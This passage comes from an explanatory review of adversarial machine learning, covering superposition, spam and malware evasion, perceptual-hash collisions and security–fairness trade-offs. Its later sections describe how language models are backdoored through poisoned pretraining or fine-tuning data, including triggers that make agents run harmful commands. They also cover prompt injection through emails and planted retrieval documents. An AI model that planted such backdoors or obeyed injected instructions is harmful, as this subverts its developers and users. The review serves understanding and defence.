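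Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data contain nothing for an attacker to exploit. Each image is entirely black or white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a rule that changes abruptly between very similar images, which made it fragile everywhere. The effect required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

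Real data sets also contain wrong labels, so the example is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the weakness in ordinary image classifiers comes from fitting those labels.

### How common these attacks are

Crawford and colleagues devised a way to count "bugs", their name for adversarial examples that don't manipulate features of the data. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same design but different random starting weights, and average the four networks' outputs. They measure how far this average moves between the original image and the attacked one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard distance between sets of probabilities. Then they divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the other networks respond to the attacked image as if it showed a different kind of object. A result near 0 means the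 attack affects only the network it was made for.

The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, counting a successful attack as a bug if it scores below 0.1.

| Training | Limit per pixel (out of 255) | Robust accuracy | Share of successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
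| Adversarial | 16 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. With a stricter cut-off of 0.01, bugs make up only 23.1% of the successful attacks on the ordinary network at the smallest limit. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between bugs and attacks on features.

At a limit of 8, a common setting in tests, hardly any attacks on the ordinary network exploited bugs. Bugs still matter at that limit, because Nakkiran's attack exploited them under the same limit and succeeded 98.6% of the time. The standard attack follows the steepest route to a wrong answer, and at a limit this large that route usually goes through features of the data. An attacker who can't use those features could look for bugs instead, so removing every non-robust feature from a network would not make it safe.

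Bugs may be easier to fix, though. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Standard adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original class 85.7% of the time. The attacks did not take the random changes into account, so a defence based on such changes might fail against an attacker who knew about it.

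Another remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. At a limit of 1, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. It did not make the features more robust. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the average change needed to manipulate them was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method gave some robustness to small input changes with no loss of standard accuracy. At least part of the weakness can apparently be repaired without the loss of accuracy that the data view implies.

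### Superposition

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features overlap. A layer that computes 20 numbers has 20 dimensions, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. At most 20 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a layer that stores 100 features has to let some of them overlap. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one image. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to toy models that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022.

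When a network reads off feature j, it gets the feature's own strength plus some interference from the others:

$$\text{reading}_j \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

Here a is the strength of a feature and v is a vector of length 1 that gives its direction. The product v_i·v_j measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

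Suppose the target feature indicates a cat's ears, and 100 other features each overlap it by 0.1, which means their directions are about 84° from it instead of 90°. If a photograph of a truck contains one of those features at strength 1, the reading for cat's ears rises by 0.1. The network can learn to ignore this by subtracting, say, 0.2 from every reading and treating negative results as zero. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 raises the reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The subtraction leaves 0.3, so the next layer receives evidence of ears that aren't there. Where an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers the feature instead. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with stored features in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights.

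Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy models, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks up to a tenth of the size of an average input. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct all 100, varying how often each feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension. Under attacks designed like those of Elhage and colleagues, the number of features per dimension correlated almost perfectly with vulnerability (r ≈ 0.99).

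Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, even when the features were equally rare. In the networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about half as large with adversarial training. But the amount of superposition didn't fully explain how vulnerable a network was. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, and vulnerability dropped when features were arranged in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features must matter as well as their number.

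### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If overlap causes the weakness, someone who knows the overlaps should be able to predict what an attack will look like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They gave a network pieces of evidence for several classes, which it had to squeeze into fewer numbers than there were classes before answering. The right answer was the class with the most total evidence, so they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the right one.

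In this network, the best small change δ for turning an answer of class j into class k is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads off the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the changes that a standard attack found by trial. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two pointed in exactly the same direction. It was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random changes scored 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored them at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed.

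The same experiments suggest one reason attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. When evidence for certain classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged the classes more similarly. The transfer rate rose to 33% when the classes were linked in pairs and to 98% when they were all linked in a circle.

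Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a widely used design for image classifiers, and narrowed the last layer before the output. An attack meant to make a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects, excluding the two classes directly involved in each attack. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

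The tightest of these layers is artificial, and it reduced standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 58.7%. But a similar effect appeared without it. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. As Stevinson and colleagues increased this penalty, the network used fewer of its 384 dimensions. Between the weakest and strongest penalties, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A routine training choice may therefore increase this kind of interference.

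They concede that their experiments show only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and they expect superposition to be the main weakness in some networks and a minor one in others.

### Beyond toy models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large network trained on photographs, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. They trained the autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its layers, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less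 superposition. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because other differences between the networks could also make them easier to rebuild.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the features that each image activated in the last stage of the classifier. Ordinary images activated 126 on average, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351, as one would expect if attacks work by changing many features at once. But images altered by a one-step attack activated only 128, so not every attack has this effect. Gorton and Lewis compared the altered images only with ordinary ones, so they didn't rule out that any strange image might activate extra features.

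*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) got a different result with another estimate, which uses sparse autoencoders to gauge how many features a layer effectively holds. If superposition causes the weakness, adversarial training should always lower this number. It did when the task was hard for the size of the network, but the number could go up when the task was easy and the network had room to spare. Neither estimate is a direct measurement, so the methods may explain the conflict.

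Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled experiments connect overlapping features to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how often this mechanism operates in ordinary deep networks or whether those networks would be vulnerable without it. They note that the experiment in which all 1,000 attacks failed gave the network more dimensions per class, rather than removing the overlap from a network of the same size. They also report that in the vision transformers, robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat as the last layer narrowed. If overlap in that layer were the main weakness, the networks with wider layers should have been noticeably harder to fool. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

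### What would tell the two explanations apart

According to the data view, some patterns in photographs are brittle and make any network that uses them brittle too, whereas according to the model view, the same pattern could be robust in one network and brittle in another. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature is robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that determine the network's answer, and brittle if it interferes with them.

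The definitions that Ilyas and colleagues used don't settle this. Nakkiran objected that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one with the same values on all ordinary data, so the definition reveals little about the data. A feature stored in superposition seems to be an example. Its value is nearly right on ordinary images, where interference is small, but badly wrong under attack. It would therefore count as a useful non-robust feature even if the pattern it tracks were perfectly robust. The explanation based on what the network responds to and the one based on how the network stores it may partly describe the same thing.

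Several findings fit both views. Attacks may transfer because networks learn the same brittle patterns, or because similar data lead them to arrange their features in similar ways. Adversarial training may lower accuracy because the network stops using useful patterns, or because it has to store fewer features to keep them separate. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the attacks in the relabelling experiment move combinations of genuinely useful features, from which a new network can learn, but they did not test this. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) traced at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment to leaked robust features, so part of the result may not depend on either explanation.

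The count of bugs can't show whether superposition is the cause either. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks with different random starts develop similar overlaps between classes. An attack on those overlaps would fool the comparison networks too, so Crawford and colleagues' method would count it as an attack on features of the data. The low share of bugs at larger limits is therefore evidence against quirks of individual networks as the main cause, but not against superposition.

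Other findings help separate the two explanations. The black and white squares show that a network can be fragile when its data are not, and Nakkiran's attacks on CIFAR-10 show that real image classifiers have weaknesses that don't come from useful patterns. But random quirks can't explain why networks trained on relabelled images classify ordinary photographs correctly. Both causes are probably real, and the main uncertainty is how much of the weakness that networks share comes from overlapping features.

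An experiment could test whether superposition or brittle patterns in the data cause the vulnerability by reducing the overlap between features in a trained image classifier while keeping its training data, size and standard accuracy the same. A large rise in robust accuracy would support the superposition account. If robust accuracy hardly changed, the patterns in the data would be the more likely cause. Shi and colleagues list this as an open question, and Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to control superposition directly in a real network.

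The cause of the vulnerability would affect what a network must give up to become robust. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, so a network of fixed size must lose some of that capacity to become robust. If they are right, a larger network could perhaps be both accurate and robust, though it would need more computation. If the useful patterns are themselves brittle, extra size would not help, and a robust network would have to do without them.

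## Would hand-designed features be safer?

If networks are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that nobody chose, or because they store too many of them, it might be safer to let people choose the features. Two reports for policymakers support this explanation of the weakness, though neither recommends hand-designed features. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Comiter (2019) argues that machine learning finds "relatively brittle" patterns. A stop sign detector learns from a finite number of photographs, while an attacker can invent endless changes that don't appear in them. Comiter adds that programmers can't patch these weaknesses like ordinary bugs, since they come from how the algorithms learn and not from a mistake in the code. Lohn compares them to hardware flaws, which are hard to fix, and notes that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it.

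A hand-written rule is easier to repair than a learned feature. An engineer whose spam filter misses "fr3e" can add it to the filter's word list, knowing that only messages containing it will score differently. Hoffman (2021) points out in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that retraining a network against one attack may change its answers to many other inputs in ways that are hard to predict. But a hand-written rule can still be easy to fool, because the spammer can quickly switch to another spelling.

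Comiter concedes in a footnote that systems built mainly on hand-designed features may also be open to attacks on their inputs. His main analogy supports this. Before D-Day, the Allies set up inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts of aerial photographs took them for an invasion force. The analysts knew what a tank was, but they looked for certain shapes and markings, and the painted balloons had them.

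### Attacks on features that people chose

Spam filters of the early 2000s, which counted words as the toy filter does, provide the longest record of attacks on hand-designed features. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which the spammer makes the easiest changes that get a message through, and the filter tries to anticipate them. Their filter did much better than one trained in the standard way.

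A year later Lowd and Meek measured how well spammers could evade filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail, as the spammer did with "meeting" in the toy filter. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past two common types of filter, even if the spammer had no feedback from the filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30 words. Anyone could read the features in these filters and see why each one helped, but the features were still non-robust because a spammer could reverse their effect without changing what the message offered.

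Detectors of malicious PDF files had the same problem. One, PDFRate, uses features that two researchers defined by hand, such as the size of the file, the author's name and counts of certain keywords. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an imitation of PDFRate built on 135 of these features was about 99% accurate on ordinary test files. But an automated attack had already evaded PDFRate by rearranging malicious files while keeping them harmful.

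The hand-defined features were easier to defend. Tong and colleagues retrained four detectors on simulated attacks that changed the feature values directly, without producing a working file, and then tested them against real altered files. The two versions of PDFRate held up well, but two detectors that relied on the file's internal structure did not. The structural detectors used 961 and 6,087 features, so the difference may be due to the number or kind of features rather than who chose them. Lohn observes that models with few inputs are often harder to evade because an attacker has fewer things to alter.

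### Two ways of matching known images

Online services look for known images of child abuse by computing a fingerprint of each uploaded picture and comparing it with a list of fingerprints of those images. The fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, should stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, uses a hand-designed method that converts the picture to greyscale, divides it into a grid and records how brightness changes across the picture. Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021, used a neural network that had learned to give altered copies of a picture the same fingerprint.

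In August 2021, within weeks of NeuralHash's announcement, a developer extracted the network from Apple's operating system, and others soon produced unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that the extracted network was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. Struppek and colleagues later showed that slight changes to a known image could also alter its fingerprint, so that the image would escape detection. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

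PhotoDNA was vulnerable to both kinds of attack. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos and colleagues altered some pictures to match a fingerprint of their choice, and others so that they no longer matched their own. PhotoDNA had lasted much longer than NeuralHash, but this may owe more to secrecy than to hand-designed features. Microsoft had kept the algorithm secret and services ran it on their own servers, whereas Apple put NeuralHash on the phones of the people it was meant to check. The studies used different attacks, so they don't show which system is harder to fool.

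### Features that an attacker can only increase

The best evidence for hand-designed features comes from malware detection. Nobody looks at a malicious program as they would at a photograph, so the attacker can change the file as much as they like, provided that it still does its damage. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, consider two ways to exploit this requirement. The first is to use only features that an attacker can't change, which they dismiss for malware because padding a file with useless material changes almost any measurement of it.

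Their alternative is to use features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, with a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. Padding then cannot make a file look less suspicious. The toy spam filter becomes monotonic if it ignores the word "meeting", the only word with a negative weight. It still blocks any message that scores 3 or more.

| Message | Score with "meeting" | Score without "meeting" |
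|---|---|---|
| "You have won a free prize, claim your free gift" | 4, blocked | 4, blocked |
| The same, plus "See you at the meeting" | 2, delivered | 4, blocked |
| The first message with both "free"s misspelled | 2, delivered | 2, delivered |
| "Free lunch at the prize committee meeting" | 1, delivered | 3, blocked |

The monotonic filter completely stops attacks that add innocent words. It does not stop misspelling, which removes a suspicious feature instead of adding an innocent one. It also blocks a real invitation to lunch.

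Gimenez and colleagues define robustness in a way that makes such limits explicit. Let M be the set of changes available to the attacker, and write P ≼ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. The function φ (phi) extracts the features, f gives the score, and τ (tau) is the score at which the detector raises an alarm. The detector is robust if, whenever P ≼ P′,

$$f(\phi(P))\ge\tau\ \Longrightarrow\ f(\phi(P'))\ge\tau$$

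In words, no permitted change can make a detected program undetected. Monotonic detectors guarantee this because permitted changes never lower a feature and raising features never lowers the score, so a score that starts at τ or above stays there. The guarantee holds however large the change is, whereas image research limits how much pixels can change. It fails if attackers find a change that is missing from M.

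Choosing suitable features takes expertise. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40, including the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports, whereas a standard set has several thousand. They warn against using proportions as features, because an attacker who can't remove text from a program can still lower the share of any one character by adding text made up of other characters.

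The guarantee reduces accuracy. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection (2020)*, a survey, credits the approach to Incer and colleagues, whose classifier stops any attack that only adds features. They reported in 2018 that it caught 62% of malware newer than its training data, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of a classifier free to use any feature. Attacks that only add features can't lower the 62%, but they might lower the unrestricted classifier's higher rate.

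None of this requires people to design the features. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one after a suitable transformation of its features. They use this result to build a detector that learns the transformation from examples of attacks. Suppose attackers can replace one system command with another that does the same job. The replacement lowers the count of the original command, so that count is not a safe feature. The sum of the two counts stays the same, and the detector can learn to use it instead. The guarantee is weaker, however, because this detector is reliable only against the kinds of change in its training examples.

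Tong and colleagues also found safer features automatically. An attacker can't change these "conserved" features individually without breaking the malicious file, yet ordinary statistical methods of feature selection missed them. When the team repeated the simulated attacks with the conserved features held fixed, the structural detectors became robust to real altered files too. These detectors even resisted attacks that changed the conserved features, whereas detectors trained on only one kind of real attack were fragile against others.

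So the features that resist attack are those tied to something the attacker needs or can't undo. Whether a person or an algorithm picked them seems to matter much less.

### The cost of forbidding useful patterns

Hoffman describes a case that resembles the old attacks on spam filters. Researchers reverse-engineered a highly accurate commercial antivirus program that used machine learning. They found that it had learned to associate certain sequences of characters with harmless files. Adding those sequences to a malicious file was enough to make the program classify it as harmless.

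The vendor could prevent the model from using such patterns, but the model might then miss more ordinary malware or flag more legitimate files. In cyber defence, the defender has to choose between catching more malware in general and catching malware disguised to fool this particular model. Hoffman gives the example of a system that looks for malware communicating with its controllers. Training it on disguised traffic can make it worse at recognising undisguised traffic.

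Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Hoffman imagines a developer choosing between a self-driving car that crashes once every million miles under normal conditions and one that is harder to attack but crashes once every hundred thousand. The second car has nine extra crashes per million miles. Assuming it resists every attack and all crashes are equally bad, it is the better choice only if attacks would cause more than nine crashes per million miles in the first car, which few developers would expect.

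Antivirus vendors can combine models instead of choosing one. Microsoft's antivirus service already used three monotonic models alongside other defences when Hoffman wrote. A monotonic model is less accurate on its own, but its operators know which disguises can't work against it, and other tools can catch malware it misses. For instance, running a suspicious file in an isolated environment may reveal behaviour that padding can't hide. Many attacks that succeed against a classifier in the laboratory fail in practice because the altered malware no longer works or another tool catches it.

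### Training data as a point of attack

Hand-designed features do not protect a model from poisoning if it still learns their weights from data. The spam filter that Nelson and colleagues poisoned in 2008 used hand-designed features based on word counts, but the attack worked because an algorithm learned the weights from training emails. A filter has no training data to corrupt only if a person sets the weights too.

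Modern systems depend on far more data from strangers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action (2026)*, a survey, cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a public collection of 400 million images for about $60. Developers also build on models that others have trained, and the survey lists distributing compromised models as a separate attack. Security companies pool their data too. Hoffman mentions a report that someone uploaded mutated ransomware to VirusTotal, a shared malware collection, possibly to mislead the detectors that learn from it.

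*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a language model's training text, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model write harmless gibberish whenever the input contained a particular trigger.

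The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the text, attacking the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

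This is consistent with the theoretical limit of Kearns and Li, which says that an attacker must control a sizeable share of the data to prevent a low overall error rate. A backdoor leaves nearly all ordinary answers unchanged, so an attacker can plant one with far less data, and standard accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor that made a model run a harmful command would survive such training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text for three small models, then trained them on clean data to act as agents, which carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor survived. In the more effective version, the agent produced the harmful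 command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of triggered prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters.

A much smaller dose of 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times the number in the earlier study, had little effect. In a single training run, a less effective version of the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor in every model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning (2026)* adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

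Clean training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training (2026)*, clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, deactivated a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. The same type of training barely affected a backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted at an earlier stage and for a different purpose. Either difference could explain the result.

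Adding clean data can even cause a model to pick up an unwanted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a second model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it continued to answer in English. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

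Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose that the tendency to answer in German is a sum of two weights, a for the task of continuing a list and b for the name Michael. In the 5,000 poisoned lists the task and the name always occur together, so the data fix only the total:

$$a+b=1$$

Training can satisfy this by putting nearly all the weight on the task, and then the name has little effect in a conversation about something else. The clean examples are ordinary lists that involve the same task without the name or the hidden tendency. Adding them pushes the task's weight, a, to 0 and leaves the name's weight, b, at 1, so the model learns that the name is what matters. The effect still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data doesn't produce it. But a set of training examples can look safe when someone tests it alone and become harmful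 in a mixture.

Finding a backdoor afterwards is also difficult. *Localize-and-Detect (2026)* describes an audit of 108 poisoned models in which the auditors had the unusual advantage of knowing which task the attacker had targeted. Over three runs, the audit detected between 61 and 64 of the models. When it also had to identify the task, it got between 53 and 56 right. Nobody can yet check a large network by reading it, the way a person can check a list of spam words.

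### Instructions and data in the same text

Language models have a further weakness that has little to do with which features they use. A developer's instructions, a user's question and a web page the model looks up all reach it as one sequence of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the model should treat only as information, such as an email it has to summarise. If the model follows them, the attacker has taken control without altering the developer's software.

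Older software had a similar problem. A website that pasted a visitor's text into a database command could run whatever the visitor typed. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Training can make it favour the developer's instructions over those in a document, but this is a learned tendency that the right wording may overcome.

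Outside text can steer a model even when it contains no instructions. The survey cited above reports an attack on systems that look up documents before they answer. Planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. The model was built to use the documents it retrieved, and it could not reliably distinguish planted ones from genuine ones.

A system that used only a list of hand-designed features would avoid prompt injection, since a filter that counts three words can't follow instructions, but it also couldn't summarise an email. Design is more practical in the system around the model. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation with as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These limits work whether the harmful command came from poisoned training data or from a document the agent has just read. Lohn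 likewise expects robustness to come mainly from whole systems. For example, a car that misreads a stop sign can still avoid a crash if its laser detects crossing traffic.

### What comes from learning and what comes from having an opponent

Evasion would exist without machine learning. It needs only a fixed rule, an opponent with a reason to get around it, and a way for that opponent to change what the rule measures and still achieve their goal. Word filters, PhotoDNA and the German analysts all met these conditions. Learning from raw data makes evasion worse, mainly because it gives the attacker thousands of inputs to adjust and lets the model rely on patterns that its developers don't know about. For example, if an antivirus program counts a certain string of characters as evidence that a file is safe, a defender who doesn't know this can't guard against attackers adding the string to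 malware.

Any model that learns from data is exposed to poisoning and membership inference, even if it learns only the weights for features that a person chose. A small, simple model can be at greater risk of membership inference, since Lohn notes that each person in a small training set has more influence on the parameters. Replacing learned features with designed ones would therefore address only part of the problem, and would give up much of the accuracy that led developers to use neural networks.

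Prompt injection is possible because developers designed the system to let one channel carry both commands and content. A developer could make the same mistake in ordinary software, but the remedy there is well known.

Hand-designed features are worth their drawbacks when the defender can specify what an attacker cannot do. Malware authors, for example, cannot make changes that stop their malware from working. No one has specified similar limits for photographs or for ordinary language, where people can express the same thing in many ways. In those fields, the choice is usually between a learned model with added security measures and a much less capable system, so it matters whom the measures disadvantage.

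## Two views on whether security conflicts with fairness and trust

Security measures usually affect honest users as well as attackers. A spam filter retrained to resist disguised scams may block more legitimate mail, and most of the extra mistakes may fall on one group of writers. Some researchers see a general conflict, in which more security means less fairness or trust. Others argue that an insecure system can't be relied on to stay fair, and that developers can often stop attackers without changing the model. Researchers between these two views look for the cause of each side effect and try to predict it.

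### Why security might cost fairness and trust

In NIST's catalogue of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues describe how security can conflict with fairness and trust. A system optimised only for accuracy tends to do badly on robustness and fairness, while one optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They also list trade-offs between explainability and robustness, and between privacy and fairness. They conclude that it may be impossible to maximise all of these properties at once, so organisations may have to decide which matter most. However, if optimising only for accuracy harms both robustness and fairness, a developer who accepts slightly lower accuracy might improve both.

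The simplest argument for a conflict is mathematical. Let F be all the models a developer could build, S the smaller set that meets a security requirement, and q(f) any measure of how good a model f is, such as its worst-group accuracy. Then

$$\max_{f\in S} q(f)\ \le\ \max_{f\in F} q(f)$$

because every model in S is also in F. A requirement can rule out the best model, but it can't create a better one.

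The inequality always holds, but it compares the best possible models, which developers rarely have. Training often misses the best model in F, and a restriction sometimes helps it find a better one, as adversarial training did for Tsipras and colleagues when they had few training examples. Developers also seldom choose a model for its worst-group accuracy. If their current model is far from the best on that measure, a more secure one could be fairer.

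A second argument is that many defences treat unusual data as suspect, and people who are rare in the data look unusual. A defender who screens training data for poison discards the examples that differ most from the rest. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, a survey of the side effects of defences, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) report that this can remove records of minorities. Collecting more data can make the bias worse, because the screening then marks more minority records as outliers. Differential privacy raises a similar concern because it limits each record's influence on the model, and a small group has few records.

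The third argument concerns secrecy. If a lender explains why it refused an applicant, a fraudster can learn from the explanation what to change. Duddu and colleagues describe attacks that use explanations to evade a model, copy it or work out whose records it was trained on. A lender that withholds explanations makes these attacks harder, but applicants and outside auditors are then less likely to notice discrimination.

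### The Pareto front

Even if no model is best at everything, some are simply worse than others. Suppose a provider can choose among four spam filters. The numbers are invented.

| Filter | Robust accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 88% |
| B | 45% | 84% |
| C | 60% | 72% |
| D | 40% | 75% |

An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Filters A, B and C are on the front, because switching from one to another always means doing worse on at least one goal. Filter D is not on the front, because replacing it with B raises robust accuracy by five points and worst-group accuracy by nine.

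Suppose the provider uses D and tests only C as a replacement. Robust accuracy rises by 20 points and worst-group accuracy falls by 3, so the provider may conclude that robustness reduces fairness, although B would have improved both. A study that compares one defended model with one undefended model can't rule out this mistake.

Filter C has 15 points more robust accuracy than B but 12 points less worst-group accuracy. The provider has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because the choice can't be settled mathematically. The front would also move if someone built a filter that scored 62% and 85%, and neither B nor C would then be on it.

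Adding goals makes the front less helpful, because with enough goals nearly every model is best at something. For example, if D were the only filter that could explain its decisions, it would return to the front once the provider cared about explanations. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers measure a new defence on all the relevant properties at once. They acknowledge that this makes testing more expensive, and that a defence that is better on one property and worse on another can't be called an improvement.

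### Why fairness might need security

A model that treats people fairly may stop doing so if an attacker can alter its training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and Twitter users soon taught it to post racist messages. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that those users needed no machine learning to do it.

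Researchers have since designed poisoning attacks that target fairness directly, and Duddu and colleagues describe several of them. Solans and colleagues (2020) used a model's gradients, which indicate how small changes would affect it, to craft training examples that widen the disparity between groups. Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) developed two attacks. One skews the boundary between the model's two answers, and the other strengthens the statistical link between a sensitive characteristic, such as sex, and the labels.

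An invented example shows why such an attack could go unnoticed. Suppose a filter learns from 10,000 messages, and 50 of them contain a phrase common among people who write English as a second language. Of these, 40 are legitimate and 10 are spam, so the phrase is evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker adds 60 messages with the phrase, all labelled as spam. Now 70 of the 110 messages with the phrase are spam, or 64%, and the filter may start to block it. Blocking the phrase would lower average accuracy by at most 0.4 points on mail like the original 10,000 messages, but everyone who uses the phrase would have legitimate mail blocked.

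Duddu and colleagues also report that poisoning works better against models trained to treat groups equally. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, suggests that this is because fairness training often gives small groups more influence over the model, which can make those groups more vulnerable to attack. A developer who trains for fairness therefore needs more protection against poisoning.

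This is a good argument for protecting training data, but it doesn't justify every security measure. An image classifier that resists small pixel changes can still be attacked by someone who corrupts its training labels. And a defence against poisoning that discards unusual records may harm the group that the attacker would have targeted.

### Protection outside the model

Raff and colleagues distinguish a model's robustness from the security of the whole process that maintains, checks and runs it, and argue that most companies should work on the second. For instance, a company can protect its training data with cryptographic signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered a file since its owner signed it. Checking a signature doesn't change what the model learns from genuine data, so it can't raise the error rate for any group. But it can't detect poison that was in the file before the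 owner signed it, which limits its value for text and images collected from strangers.

To decide when a robust model is worth having, Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

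$$z = A\,p$$

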